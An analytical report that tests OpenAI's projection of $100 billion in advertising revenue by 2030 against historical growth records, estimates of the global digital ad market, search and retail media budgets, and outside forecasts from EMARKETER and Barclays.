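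However, Mauboussin and Callahan's 75 years of data already include the integrated circuit and the commercial internet. About half of the 25 fastest growth records for companies of this size date from the 1990s, so a technology boom seems to produce more extreme cases. But most of the companies on that list grew mainly by buying or merging with others, as AOL did. Mauboussin and Callahan name Alphabet, Tesla and the payments company Block among more recent companies that relied less on acquisitions. Google's total revenue grew by a little over 70% a year from 2003 to 2008, which gives an idea of how fast the best companies have grown from this size without a large merger, and OpenAI's advertising revenue would have to grow at twice that rate.

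### From $10 billion to $100 billion

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, could find only seven US companies in the past fifty years that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly sales within ten years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and Google took ten. An Epoch AI chart described by Mordi also includes Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which are probably three of the other four. If so, each took between seven and ten years. OpenAI expected to grow that much in about three years.

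Calculating a base rate requires both the number of companies that succeeded and the number that reached $10 billion but got no further. The Decoder mentions two companies that grew quickly and then stayed below $40 billion, the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy.

Epoch AI's comparison also concerns total revenue, but it fits the later part of the advertising forecast, when OpenAI's ad revenue is projected to grow from $11 billion in 2027 to $100 billion in 2030. Meta's ad revenue took seven years to cover the same range, and Google's took eleven. High percentage growth is easier for a business that starts near zero, but a business with $11 billion in ad sales no longer has that advantage.

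### What AI companies' growth in 2026 changes

Anthropic may already be breaking the seven-year record. In the Epoch AI newsletter *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) put its annualized run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $65 billion at the end of July 2026. OpenAI's run rate tripled in a year, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion. Some of Anthropic's growth came at OpenAI's expense, but You and Bye found that the two companies' combined run rate also grew 3.5-fold in under eight months, from $30 billion to $105 billion.

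These figures are run rates, not a year's sales, and the two companies count sales through cloud companies such as Amazon differently. Anthropic books everything the customer pays, while OpenAI books only its own share. Even so, the growth is far faster than one would expect from the older records.

OpenAI's actual sales have also grown quickly. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up almost 50% on the previous quarter and nearly three times the figure a year earlier, as Kitson reported in *OpenAI sees quarterly revenue rise by nearly 50% to $10bn* (2026). OpenAI needed about $24 billion in revenue in 2026 to stay on course for $284 billion in 2030 at a steady pace. If its November run rate of about $50 billion holds through December, it will have brought in around $29 billion from April to December alone.

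Forecasters who relied on past cases have underestimated OpenAI before. In 2025 FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expected ChatGPT to have 62 million consumer subscriptions by mid-2027, and noted that even this would be faster growth than Amazon Prime, Netflix or Apple Music had at a similar size. ChatGPT now has more than 100 million paying users, though many may be on the cheap Go plan.

OpenAI's growth appears to be slowing. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI's own investors’*, relayed reports that the company's run rate was nearing $50 billion in September and that it expected $70 billion by the end of the year. At the end of November, the run rate was still about $50 billion.

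For the advertising forecast, it matters more that very little of this growth came from ads. In August, ads accounted for $1 billion of OpenAI's run rate of more than $40 billion, or about 2.5%. You and Bye suggest that growth took off when AI agents became good enough at writing software, and they think it could settle down again unless the models pass another threshold of that kind. Companies that pay for coding agents are buying a new kind of labor, while those that advertise on ChatGPT are buying something they can already get from Google, Meta and many others.

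The surge is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can meet its total revenue forecast, but weak evidence that it can meet its advertising forecast. The ad business's first result is evidence against the advertising forecast. If OpenAI sells a little over $700 million of ads in 2026, as its run rates suggest, its ad revenue will have to grow about 140-fold in four years, or roughly 245% a year, to meet the forecast.

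### Amazon's advertising business

A new product line inside a large company can grow faster than the company as a whole because it starts small and can use the company's existing customers, staff and money. Meta's Reels, for example, passed a $50 billion run rate about five years after its launch in 2020. Mauboussin and Callahan's samples consist of whole companies, so they probably understate how often a single product line grows very fast. Mauboussin and Callahan acknowledge this mismatch in their test of Oracle's cloud business.

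Amazon is the best comparison for OpenAI among advertising businesses because it also added ads to a service that hundreds of millions of people already used for something else. Many of the people who see Amazon's ads are about to buy something, and Amazon can see whether they do, which is an advantage OpenAI wants.

Amazon first published its ad revenue in February 2022, reporting $31.2 billion for 2021, according to Silicon Republic's *Amazon lifts the lid on its $31bn advertising business* (2022). Because Amazon hadn't reported advertising separately before, it is harder to tell when its ad revenue passed $2.5 billion or $11 billion. But its later figures show that it didn't grow from $2.5 billion to $100 billion in four years. Its ad revenue was $78 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, as Rijo reported in *Amazon ad growth halves to 11% as DoorDash buys Instacart for $17bn*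 (2026), so it still hadn't reached $100 billion nearly five years after reaching $31 billion.

Over those years it added $47 billion to its annual ad revenue, which is the amount OpenAI expects to add in 2030 alone.

Amazon's ad revenue grew by 10.9% in the third quarter of 2026, to $19.64 billion. That understates the trend, because Amazon had moved its Prime Day sale from July to June in most large countries, and ad spending moved with it. Ad revenue for the second and third quarters combined grew by about 18%, and Amazon expects growth in the high teens in the fourth. At that pace, its annual ad revenue will first exceed $100 billion in 2028.

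Amazon's annual ad revenue almost certainly first exceeded $25 billion in 2021. Growth was faster than 33% for much of that year, and even 33% growth for the full year would put 2020 revenue at about $23.5 billion. Amazon is thus likely to take about seven years to get from $25 billion to $100 billion, compared with five for Meta, eight for Google and two in OpenAI's forecast.

Amazon's ad business grew very fast for a short time. MediaPost's *Amazon Ad Business Reaches $31B, Solidifies Position In Digital's Big 3* reports growth of 76% in the first quarter of 2021 and 88% in the second, which included Prime Day. Growth fell to 33% by the fourth quarter. OpenAI forecasts that its ad revenue will grow 89% in 2030, the slowest year in its forecast. Amazon came close to that rate in one quarter, during a boom in online shopping and with a much smaller ad business than OpenAI expects to have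 by then.

### ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, has also built a large ad business. Mauboussin and Callahan's samples cover only US public companies, so their results would be the same even if ByteDance had grown faster than every company in them.

Evidence about ByteDance's growth is much weaker than Amazon's or Meta's accounts. ByteDance is private and doesn't publish audited results, so outsiders rely on press reports and estimates. Its total revenue also includes online shopping, virtual gifts that viewers buy for livestreamers, and other businesses, so outsiders can't tell from it how long ByteDance's advertising took to grow from $2.5 billion, or whether that growth came near the pace in OpenAI's forecast.

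## What share of the world's digital advertising $100 billion would be

To sell $100 billion of advertising in 2030, OpenAI would need 7% to 9% of the world's digital advertising, a smaller share than Google or Meta held when each first sold that much. But it would also need about a third of the market's growth between 2026 and 2030, and Google, Meta and Amazon now take most of the growth.

### How large the market is

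The highest estimate of digital advertising in 2026 is more than a third above the lowest, which comes from the accounting firm PwC. According to PwC's *Global entertainment and media advertising revenues to hit US$1.4 trillion in 2030* (2026), internet advertising grew 12.2% in 2025 to $755.6 billion and will grow by an average of 7.2% a year until 2030. At that average rate, it would be $810 billion in 2026 and $1,070 billion in 2030.

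EMARKETER, a market research firm, has a higher figure. Its *Worldwide Ad Spending H1 2026* (Cramer-Flood, 2026) puts advertising of all kinds at $1.17 trillion in 2026, with digital approaching $1 trillion. The firm also expects Amazon to sell $82.07 billion of ads in 2026, or 9.0% of the world's digital advertising (Digital IT News, *Meta to Overtake Google in Digital Ad Revenue by End of 2026*, 2026), which gives a closer estimate of about $912 billion for the whole digital market (82.07 ÷ 0.090).

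In its December 2026 forecast update, WPP Media, which buys advertising space for large companies, expected social media to bring in $453.9 billion that year, or 34.5% of all advertising revenue, according to Sostav's *WPP Media прогнозирует рост мирового рекламного рынка на 8,5% в 2027 году* (2026). That implies total advertising revenue of $1,316 billion. A year earlier, WPP Media (2025) had estimated that 83.7% of advertising in 2026 would be digital, which would be $1,101 billion of the new total.

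WARC, a company that tracks advertising spending, has the highest figure for all advertising in 2026, at $1,343 billion (Rijo, 2026, *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3% to $394.6bn in 2026*). Its figures for social media, search, online video and retail media (ads that shops sell on their own sites and apps) add up to $948 billion.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as digital. WPP Media's 83.7% includes streaming television, electronic billboards and the online versions of newspapers and radio. Magna (2025), another forecaster, separates companies that have always been digital from traditional media owners, and put the digital companies' share of advertising at 73% in 2025. The advertising group dentsu expects digital to take 71.4% of spending in 2027, or $828 billion. Sostav points out that dentsu measures what advertisers spend, while WPP Media measures what sellers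 earn. The forecasters also cover different places. Dentsu's *Ad Spend Growth Is Projected to Slow to 5.0% in 2026* (2026) covers 56 national markets, and PwC covers 53 countries and territories.

OpenAI's share is also larger when the market total excludes what ad companies pay their partners, because OpenAI has no publishers to pay and its own revenue stays the same. EMARKETER gives Google 26.4% of digital advertising, according to TechBriefly's *Meta projected to surpass Google in ad revenue by 2026* (2026). That is about $241 billion, but Google's results suggest around $330 billion of ad revenue in 2026, so EMARKETER evidently deducts much of what Google pays its partners. WARC apparently doesn't. Its forecast of $659.6 billion in combined ad sales for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta is close to the sum of the estimates for the three companies, $662 billion.

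### The share OpenAI would need each year

PwC's forecast runs to 2030. The table extends EMARKETER's market figure at PwC's growth rate of 7.2% a year. For WPP Media, it uses the company's forecast of 8.5% growth in 2027 and then 6.3% a year, the five-year rate it gave in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *WPP Media sees AI as advertising's $1.3 trillion growth engine in 2026* (2026). The table holds digital's share of WPP Media's total at 83.7%, which is probably a little low for 2030.

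| Year | OpenAI's forecast | Share of PwC's market | Share of EMARKETER's market | Share of WPP Media's market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | 0.3% of $810 billion | 0.3% of $912 billion | 0.2% of $1,101 billion |
| 2027 | $11 billion | 1.3% of $868 billion | 1.1% of $978 billion | 0.9% of $1,195 billion |
| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.7% of $931 billion | 2.4% of $1,048 billion | 2.0% of $1,270 billion |
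| 2029 | $53 billion | 5.3% of $998 billion | 4.7% of $1,123 billion | 3.9% of $1,350 billion |
| 2030 | $100 billion | 9.3% of $1,070 billion | 8.3% of $1,204 billion | 7.0% of $1,435 billion |

The sums for 2030 are 100 ÷ 1,070 = 9.3% at the high end and 100 ÷ 1,435 = 7.0% at the low end.

To reach $100 billion, OpenAI would have to gain eight percentage points of the digital advertising market, as EMARKETER measures it, in four years. EMARKETER expects Amazon's share to rise by one point in two years, from 8.0% in 2024 to 9.0% in 2026.

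The market could be larger than any of these forecasts. In June 2025, WPP expected advertising revenue of $1.08 trillion that year and growth of 5.4% a year until 2030, according to LBBOnline's *Mid Year Global Advertising Forecast Update* (2025). That would give $1.40 trillion in 2030. WPP Media's latest figures, extended in the same way as in the table, give $1.71 trillion, or 22% more. Some of the increase comes from a higher estimate of past revenue, because the December 2026 forecast implies that the market was already $1.19 trillion in 2025. If digital advertising kept growing at 12% a year from WPP Media's 2026 level, OpenAI's $100 billion would be only 5.8% of it in 2030.

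A recession would have the opposite effect. WPP Media's *2026 Global Midyear Forecast* (June 2026) assumed in its main forecast that there would be no global recession and that the conflict with Iran would end.

### Without China, and against search alone

All of these totals include China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. WARC expects Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to earn $659.6 billion, or 59.7% of advertising outside China, so that market is $1,105 billion (659.6 ÷ 0.597). China accounts for the other $238 billion, or 17.7% of the world total.

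That percentage covers all advertising. If China has the same share of digital advertising and keeps it until 2030, OpenAI would need between 8.5% and 11.4% of the market outside China.

Chinese companies also advertise abroad. Kate Scott-Dawkins of WPP Media says in The Media Leader's *WPP Media upgrades growth forecast despite macro headwinds* (2026) that exports of electric vehicles and other goods are "driving a lot of advertising revenue" outside China. OpenAI could sell ads to these exporters even though it has no users in their home market. WARC's figure for the rest of the world probably already includes this spending. If it doesn't, excluding all of China's advertising is slightly too strict.

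Search advertising is the closest existing business to ads in ChatGPT. WARC puts it at $295.7 billion in 2026 and expects it to grow 8.8% in 2027. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will reach $414 billion in 2030.

| Year | Share of digital advertising outside China | Share of search advertising |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3% to 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 2027 | 1.1% to 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 2028 | 2.4% to 3.3% | 7.1% |
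| 2029 | 4.8% to 6.5% | 13.9% |
| 2030 | 8.5% to 11.4% | 24.1% |

PwC's forecast for search gives a similar result. Samil PwC's *디지털혁신의시대, 더중요해지는 ‘사람의경험’* (2026), the Korean edition of the outlook, forecasts $402.7 billion of paid search in 2030, with $188.2 billion from searches on shopping sites such as Amazon and $214.5 billion from traditional search engines. OpenAI's $100 billion would be 25% of the total, or 47% of the amount from traditional search engines.

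The 47% figure is probably too high. PwC's growth rate implies that traditional search is worth about $185 billion in 2026, but Google alone reported $63 billion of search revenue in the third quarter. PwC may be leaving out payments to partners or some kinds of search ads.

WPP Media has a narrower category called generative search, which covers ads in chatbots and in search engines' AI answers. WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) projects that the category will bring in over $100 billion by 2030. The forecast's slides put it at more than 9% of all advertising, which would be around $150 billion. To reach $100 billion, OpenAI would need about two-thirds of that total, which also includes ads in Google's AI answers.

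### The share of market growth

Most advertisers will keep buying what already works for them, so it is easier to sell them something new when their budgets are growing. A second test is therefore to compare the revenue OpenAI expects to add with the revenue the whole market will add.

OpenAI's forecast rises by $97.5 billion between 2026 and 2030. In PwC's market, the sum is:

97.5 ÷ (1,070 − 810) = 97.5 ÷ 260 = 37.5%.

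In WPP Media's larger market, it is:

97.5 ÷ (1,435 − 1,101) = 97.5 ÷ 334 = 29.2%.

Using EMARKETER's figure for the market, the result is in between, at 33%. Excluding China, the range is 35% to 46%. Each figure rises by less than one percentage point if the starting point is the about $700 million in ads that OpenAI is likely to sell in 2026, rather than the $2.5 billion it projected.

The forecast is steeper in later years than these averages suggest. In 2027 OpenAI needs $8.5 billion of new revenue, or 9% to 15% of the market's growth. In 2030 it needs $47 billion. PwC expects the market to grow by $72 billion that year and WPP Media expects $85 billion, so OpenAI would have to win between 55% and 65% of the growth.

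The combined ad revenue of Google, Meta and Amazon is on course to rise by about $103 billion in 2026, which is about 72% of the $143 billion growth that WARC's figures imply for all advertising. If the three companies kept that share and OpenAI took a third of the growth, the total would be more than 100%, so other sellers' combined ad revenue would have to fall.

EMARKETER expects the three companies' combined share of digital advertising to rise slightly from 62.3% by 2028. If it instead stays at 62.3% until 2030 and OpenAI meets its forecast, all the other sellers, from ByteDance and Microsoft to small news sites, would together earn $341 billion in 2026, $370 billion in 2028, about the same in 2029, and $354 billion in 2030. OpenAI could therefore grow as planned through 2029 without reducing anyone else's revenue, but in 2030 it would have to take sales from other companies.

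Winning this much of the growth has a precedent. PwC's *Global Entertainment and Media Outlook 2024–28* reported that internet advertising grew by $52.5 billion, or 10.1%, in 2023, which puts the market at about $520 billion in 2022. By 2025 the market had grown by $236 billion, according to PwC's latest figures. Meta's ad revenue rose by $82.6 billion over those three years, equal to 35% of the market's growth, and Google's rose by $70.2 billion, equal to 30%.

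The comparison is rough, because PwC seems to have since raised its estimates for past years, and Google's revenue includes money it passes on to partners. More importantly, both companies already sold more than $110 billion of ads in 2022, so existing customers could account for much of their growth.

### What Google and Meta held at $100 billion

OpenAI has one clear advantage over Google and Meta at the same size, because the market is now much larger. Meta's ad revenue first passed $100 billion in 2021, when it reached $114.9 billion. Assuming the market grew 10.1% in 2022, as it did in 2023, it was worth $472 billion in 2021, and Meta's share was 24%.

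Google's advertising revenue first passed $100 billion in 2018, when it reached $116.3 billion. Working back at the same 10.1% growth rate gives a market of $354 billion that year and a Google share of 33%, or 25% after payments to partners. Growth was probably faster than that in some of those years, given the boom of 2021, which would make the 2018 market smaller and Google's share larger.

OpenAI would need 7% to 9% of the world's digital ad spending to earn $100 billion. It could reach that size without becoming advertisers' main choice, which Google and Meta had to do. If every company spent the same share of its digital ad budget on ChatGPT, a company with a budget of $1 million a year would spend $70,000 to $93,000 there.

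The lower share doesn't make the forecast's speed any more likely, though.

### The shift from print and television

Google and Meta also benefited from the shift of advertising budgets to the internet. Battelle puts digital's share of those budgets at less than 5% in 2001, 6% in 2006 and more than 70% today, and argues that the shift is now over.

Magna, dentsu, EMARKETER and WPP Media estimate digital's share at 71% to 84%, which supports his figure for today. The older figures are harder to check, but the one for 2006 is plausible. Advertisers in the United States spent $281.7 billion on all advertising that year, according to IBISWorld's *Total advertising expenditure* (2026), and 6% of that is $16.9 billion. Google sold $10.5 billion of ads worldwide in 2006, a large part of it in the United States, so it would have had a big share of a small market, as one would expect.

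In the same series, US spending on all advertising rose from $231.3 billion in 2001 to $332.4 billion in 2018, only about 2% a year. At that rate, online companies could grow as fast as they did in the US only by taking money from newspapers, television and other media.

Less of that money is left for OpenAI. EMARKETER's figures imply about $258 billion of non-digital advertising in 2026, and OpenAI's extra $97.5 billion would be 38% of it. Much of this advertising is also a poor match for a chatbot. A car maker that buys a television spot during a football match wants millions of people to remember its name, while a ChatGPT ad reaches somebody who has just asked about a product. MediaCat's *AI gold rush powering advertising’s growth, says WPP Media* (2026) reports that WPP Media doubts companies will build brand recognition in chatbot conversations.

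Battelle understates how fast digital advertising is still growing. By PwC's figures, it grew by $82 billion in 2025, much more than the entire US online market he describes in 2006.

### Which budgets OpenAI could take from

This table compares OpenAI's projected $97.5 billion with the totals for the main kinds of advertising in WPP Media's December forecast. Those totals are worldwide, so OpenAI could compete for only part of each.

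| Kind of advertising | Revenue in 2026 | $97.5 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | $453.9 billion | 21% |
| Search, including AI answers | $279.5 billion | 35% |
| Retail and other commerce sites | $201.3 billion | 48% |
| Television, including streaming | $174.7 billion | 56% |

Search advertising is the most likely source of the $100 billion so far. The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026) reports that AI search is the fastest-growing kind of advertising, but that much of its growth comes from traditional search budgets. Google sells most traditional search ads and also puts ads in its own AI answers, so it can keep much of that money even when people switch to AI search.

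Social media is the largest source, and there is some reason to think chatbots could take from it. WPP Media expects growth in social media advertising to slow from 21.5% in 2026 to 12% in 2027. In June the company attributed a similar slowdown to people spending less time on social platforms, new age limits and the arrival of chatbots as another place to spend time. But advertisers don't shift their spending just because users go elsewhere, and Dataconomy reports that EMARKETER expects Meta's ad revenue to grow 24.1% in 2026.

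EMARKETER's analyst Drew Spink thinks that Google, Meta and Amazon have a compounding advantage in customer data, AI and audience size that smaller platforms can't match at a similar cost or speed. Samil PwC similarly argues that as AI models become commonplace, companies with exclusive data on many logged-in users will gain an edge. This helps the incumbents most, but it could help OpenAI against nearly everyone else, because few companies have hundreds of millions of logged-in users.

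OpenAI could also enlarge the market instead of taking revenue from other ad sellers. A small business whose search campaigns were never profitable might find that ChatGPT ads bring in customers, and spend money it would otherwise have kept. If all of OpenAI's $97.5 billion were extra spending, total advertising would have to grow by 8.3% a year until 2030, instead of the 6.9% in WPP Media's forecast. That isn't outlandish, given that WPP Media raised its growth forecast for 2026 from 7.1% to 11% within a year.

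However, advertising is already unusually large compared with the economy. In its midyear forecast for 2026, WPP Media expects advertising to reach its highest share of world GDP since 1999, above the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000. Part of the recent growth comes from AI companies buying ads with investors' money. Dot-com companies did the same, and US advertising fell 6.5% in 2001 when their funding ran out. OpenAI would be relying on faster growth in a market that has rarely stayed this large relative to the economy.

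### Shops' promotion budgets and commissions

Companies also spend money outside their advertising budgets to sell things. A biscuit maker, for example, pays supermarkets for discounts, displays and good shelf positions, which forecasters don't usually count as advertising. If people start choosing groceries by asking ChatGPT, the biscuit maker might pay OpenAI to be among the suggestions and pay supermarkets less for shelf space.

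Retail media has already drawn on this kind of money. Forrester's *Global Retail Media Spend To Top $300 Billion By 2030* forecasts that it will grow from $184 billion in 2025 to $312 billion in 2030, or 11% a year. The increase from 2026 to 2030 is about $108 billion, and OpenAI's projected increase of $97.5 billion would be equal to 90% of that. WPP Media warned in June that retail media could struggle as people shop more through chatbots and AI agents, so OpenAI may well be able to win some of this money.

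But PwC, WARC and WPP Media already count retail media in their totals. If OpenAI wins that spending from Amazon or Walmart, it is taking a share of the same market, so the tests above become no easier. Only promotion money that shops haven't yet turned into advertising would add to the totals.

China is also by far the largest market for retail media, according to MediaCat. Forrester expects Europe, Latin America and the rest of Asia-Pacific to spend $74 billion on retail media in 2030. Even all of that would fall short of OpenAI's $100 billion target, so OpenAI would also need a large part of the spending in North America, where Amazon is strongest.

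Commissions are another possibility. Suppose OpenAI took 5% of every purchase that people made through ChatGPT. To earn $100 billion, it would need $2 trillion of sales:

$100 billion ÷ 0.05 = $2,000 billion.

If about 1.7 billion people see ads in 2030, as OpenAI's revenue per user implies, each would have to buy almost $1,200 of goods a year through ChatGPT. At a 10% commission, the amount would be almost $600. Those are large amounts for an average that includes many people in poorer countries.

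Commissions could still supply part of the money, especially for hotels and other expensive purchases. But a shop that pays OpenAI a commission on a sale has less to spend on advertising to the same customer, so OpenAI couldn't just add commissions to the ad revenue it already expects. OpenAI might also count commissions under a different line of its forecast, since they aren't clearly advertising revenue.

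### OpenAI's rank among advertising companies in 2030

Google is on course to sell more than three times as much advertising in 2026 as OpenAI forecasts for itself in 2030. OpenAI would therefore still be far behind Google in 2030, although EMARKETER wrote in April that the forecast would put it on a par with major competitors like Google by then.

The next table assumes that the established companies grow at 7.2% a year, PwC's rate for the whole market. Amazon's figure starts from EMARKETER's forecast of $97 billion for 2027 and grows at the market rate after that.

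| Company | Latest estimate | Ad revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $330 billion (2026) | $436 billion |
| Meta | $250 billion (2026) | $330 billion |
| Amazon | $82 billion (2026) | $120 billion |
| ByteDance | at least $69 billion (2025) | at least $98 billion |
| OpenAI | $0.7 billion (2026) | $100 billion (its forecast) |

ByteDance's figure is the least certain. WPP Media's June 2026 list of the five largest advertising sellers put Google first, followed by Meta, ByteDance, Amazon and Alibaba, with a combined 58% of the world's advertising. If the list is in order of size and refers to 2025, ByteDance sold more than Amazon's $69 billion that year. Subtracting Google, Meta and Amazon from the combined total leaves about $133 billion for ByteDance and Alibaba, so Alibaba sold at most $64 billion. If its sales grew at the market's rate, Alibaba would reach no more than $91 billion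 in 2030.

OpenAI would therefore probably rank fifth, or fourth if ByteDance grows more slowly than the market. It would overtake Alibaba, Microsoft, Tencent and every television company. AdExchanger's *Ad Revenue Stands To Grow By 8.9% This Year* (2026) reports that Disney, the largest traditional media company, ranks 11th in 2026.

Google and Meta would remain far ahead even if OpenAI grew entirely at their expense. If OpenAI took all of its extra $97.5 billion from Google, Google would still sell about $339 billion of ads in 2030, slightly more than it does now.

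## What outside forecasters expect from chatbot advertising

Forecasts of ChatGPT's 2030 ad revenue by analysts outside OpenAI range from about $10 billion to more than $100 billion, but two of the high forecasts appear to repeat OpenAI's own projection.

### EMARKETER's forecast for the United States

EMARKETER's forecast is the most detailed, and it covers only the United States. Elliott (2026), in *US AI Advertising Forecast 2026*, expects advertisers to spend $68.25 billion on AI advertising in 2030, up from $32.03 billion in 2026. Very little of that is for ads in chatbots:

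| Kind of AI advertising | What it includes | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ads next to AI answers | Ordinary paid listings on a results page that also has an AI summary, such as Google's AI Overviews | $26.42 billion | about $39.6 billion |
| Conversational search | Ads inside a search engine's chat mode, such as Google AI Mode or Bing Copilot Search | about $4.7 billion | about $23.3 billion |
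| Standalone chatbots | Ads inside ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant | $0.96 billion | $5.41 billion |

The 2026 figures for the first and last rows come from EMARKETER's *AI advertising booms as audiences and spending shift away from traditional search*. The 2030 figure for the first row comes from EMARKETER's *The AI advertising race isn't playing out as expected for marketers*, which puts that row's share at 58%. The conversational search figures are the remainder of each year's total.

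The first category explains why the total is already so large. When somebody searches Google for running shoes, a shoe shop's ordinary paid listing counts as AI advertising only if the page also has AI content, such as an AI summary, according to EMARKETER's (2026) data notes.

Elliott expects conversational search to add more ad revenue than chatbots by 2030, nearly $19 billion compared with $4.5 billion. Chatbot ad revenue would grow slightly faster in percentage terms because it starts from a smaller base.

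These categories are new, and the firm's earlier forecasts are not comparable. Cyprus Mail's *AI-driven search ad spending set to surge to $26 billion by 2029* (2025) reported an EMARKETER forecast that US spending on AI search ads would rise from just over $1 billion in 2025 to nearly $26 billion in 2029. The 2026 forecast implies that search ads next to AI answers were worth about $10.5 billion in 2025. The firm made the earlier forecast in mid-2025, so it probably began counting more kinds of ads afterward rather than having misjudged the market by a factor of ten.

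### Why EMARKETER expects so little from chatbots

Elliott doubts that advertisers will keep paying high prices for ads in chatbots. He compares ChatGPT's launch price, $60 per thousand ads shown, to Super Bowl ad prices, which a corner deli would never pay. PPC Land (2026) reports that the price had dropped to $25 by mid-April and that Elliott expects it to fall to about $15 by 2030.

He also thinks that chatbots have room for fewer ads than search pages do. To reach even EMARKETER's figure, he says, they would need to put ads in nearly every commercial answer. A rough calculation supports him. At $15 per thousand, $5.41 billion pays for this many ads:

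($5.41 billion ÷ $15) × 1,000 = 361 billion ads.

Mobile Dev Memo assumes that a tenth of OpenAI's weekly users will live in the United States and Canada. If OpenAI reaches its 2.75 billion weekly users, and they each send as many messages as users did in 2025, ChatGPT will receive about 370 billion messages a year from those two countries. Elliott's price and revenue figure would then require almost one ad per message, including messages about homework and computer code. Other chatbots would show some of the ads, but the two figures are still consistent only if people use chatbots much more or see several ads at a time.

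Finally, he argues that people will do most of their AI searching on Google. Regular AI users were more likely than average to tell EMARKETER that they search on Google several times a day. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s ad inventory expands, attracts big brands despite basic ad tools* cites Comscore data in which AI tools account for only 3.3% of the time Americans spend discovering things online.

Parts of this case are weaker than they seem. OpenAI's $100 billion would be about a quarter of the world's search advertising in 2030, although Elliott says the most optimistic forecasts require AI to replace search entirely. Prices also don't have to keep falling, since Meta's average price per ad rose 6.5-fold in two years. OpenAI is still able to add more ads, as people using ChatGPT's mobile app saw about twice as many per hour in July as in April, according to Sensor Tower data in the same EMARKETER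 article.

EMARKETER (2026) has also modeled a scenario in which chatbots take a large part of the ad money from Google's AI search products, partly because it expects Google to put ads in its Gemini chatbot in 2027. If all conversational search ad spending went to chatbots, they would sell about $29 billion of ads in the United States in 2030, which OpenAI would have to share with Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

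### Where "90% short" comes from

In June Elliott wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI expects about $50 billion of US ad revenue in 2030, and that EMARKETER thinks the whole market available to it will be a tenth of that. The sum is:

1 − (5.41 ÷ 50) = 0.89, or 89% short.

OpenAI hasn't published a US share of its forecast, so the $50 billion is based on a fair guess that about half of the $100 billion would come from the United States. Applying Facebook's regional differences in revenue per user to Mobile Dev Memo's mix of users gives the United States and Canada about 45% of OpenAI's ad revenue. The United States accounts for 40% of all advertising and roughly 60% of advertising in AI search, according to WPP Media's midyear forecast, as reported by AdExchanger. The gap would be 86% if OpenAI expected 40% of its ad revenue from the United States, and 91% if it expected 60%.

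Many reports leave out this step. Goodwin's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads could miss $100 billion revenue target* compares the US forecast of $5.41 billion directly with OpenAI's worldwide target of $100 billion. That comparison would give a gap of 95%, not 90%, and it's wrong anyway because it excludes OpenAI's potential sales abroad. The article also lists Google AI Mode as a standalone chatbot, although EMARKETER counts it as conversational search.

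Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI's ad strategy faces a major reality check* correctly notes that EMARKETER did not forecast OpenAI's global revenue, but presents $5.41 billion as the total for all chatbots without saying that it covers only the US. EMARKETER is partly to blame, because its *ChatGPT ad revenues may fall 90% short of OpenAI's 2030 target* compares US revenue with OpenAI's full $100 billion target before mentioning that the EMARKETER figure is US-only.

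EMARKETER's figure doesn't support OpenAI's forecast even after the mistake is corrected. If the United States accounted for half of all chatbot advertising, the figure would correspond to about $11 billion worldwide for all chatbots combined.

### Revenue per query

One popular way to test the forecast is to estimate how much OpenAI would earn from each query, meaning each message a user sends. In a widely quoted estimate, revenue per query rises from $0.002 in 2026 to $0.041 in 2030. The estimate comes from a research note that Barclays published on April 14, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT targets Google's $224bn search ad business with $102bn bet* (2026). Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* credits it to EMARKETER, which only reproduced it in a table.

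At the 2030 price, OpenAI would need this many queries:

$100 billion ÷ $0.041 = 2.44 trillion a year, or 6.7 billion a day.

That is a little under half of the 5.25 trillion searches a year that Barclays uses for Google. In July 2025, ChatGPT was receiving messages at a rate of more than 900 billion a year, so queries would have to rise to 2.6 times that level. At the 2026 price of $0.002 per query, OpenAI would need 50 trillion queries, nearly ten times as many as Google.

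Barclays assumes that each user who can see ads will keep sending four queries a day until 2030. All the growth in its forecast therefore comes from adding users, whose number rises from 0.7 billion to 1.7 billion, and from earning about 17 times as much per query. But use per person may fall. Digiday cites estimates by Apptopia, an app analytics company, that the time each daily user spent in ChatGPT fell 18% between early March and mid-May, though people may be sending as many messages in less time.

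By 2030 OpenAI would earn $0.041 per query, 96% of what Google earned per search in 2025. OpenAI needs that amount whatever Google earns, and if Google's revenue per search rose 5% a year, it would be only about 75% of Google's 2030 level. A digital marketer quoted by PPC Land therefore has it backwards in objecting that the projection works only if Google fails to raise its own revenue per search. A better objection is that people often go to Google to buy something, while most ChatGPT messages are about something else. If a fifth of messages are commercial, as OpenAI's head of ad sales claims, each of those would have to earn about 20 cents.

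### Forecasts that repeat OpenAI's numbers

Barclays projects that ChatGPT's ad revenue will rise from $2.4 billion in 2026 to $102 billion in 2030. Those figures, and Barclays' figures for revenue per user and advertising's share of OpenAI's revenue, match what OpenAI told investors, according to news reports. Barclays is unlikely to have reached all of them independently, so its own contribution was probably the number of queries and the comparison with Google.

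The Barclays note's figure of 1.7 billion users in 2030 counts only people eligible to see ads, which supports the earlier inference that OpenAI's revenue per user also counts only those people. But Barclays may have calculated that number by dividing revenue by revenue per user, in which case it adds no new evidence.

The forecast that Digiday attributes to Enders Analysis also seems to be OpenAI's own. Digiday reports that the firm expects about $25 billion of ad revenue in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $102 billion in 2030. The first two figures match OpenAI's April 2026 projections, and the third matches The Information's version of OpenAI's projection for 2030. Enders most likely charted OpenAI's forecast, and Digiday mistook it for the firm's own.

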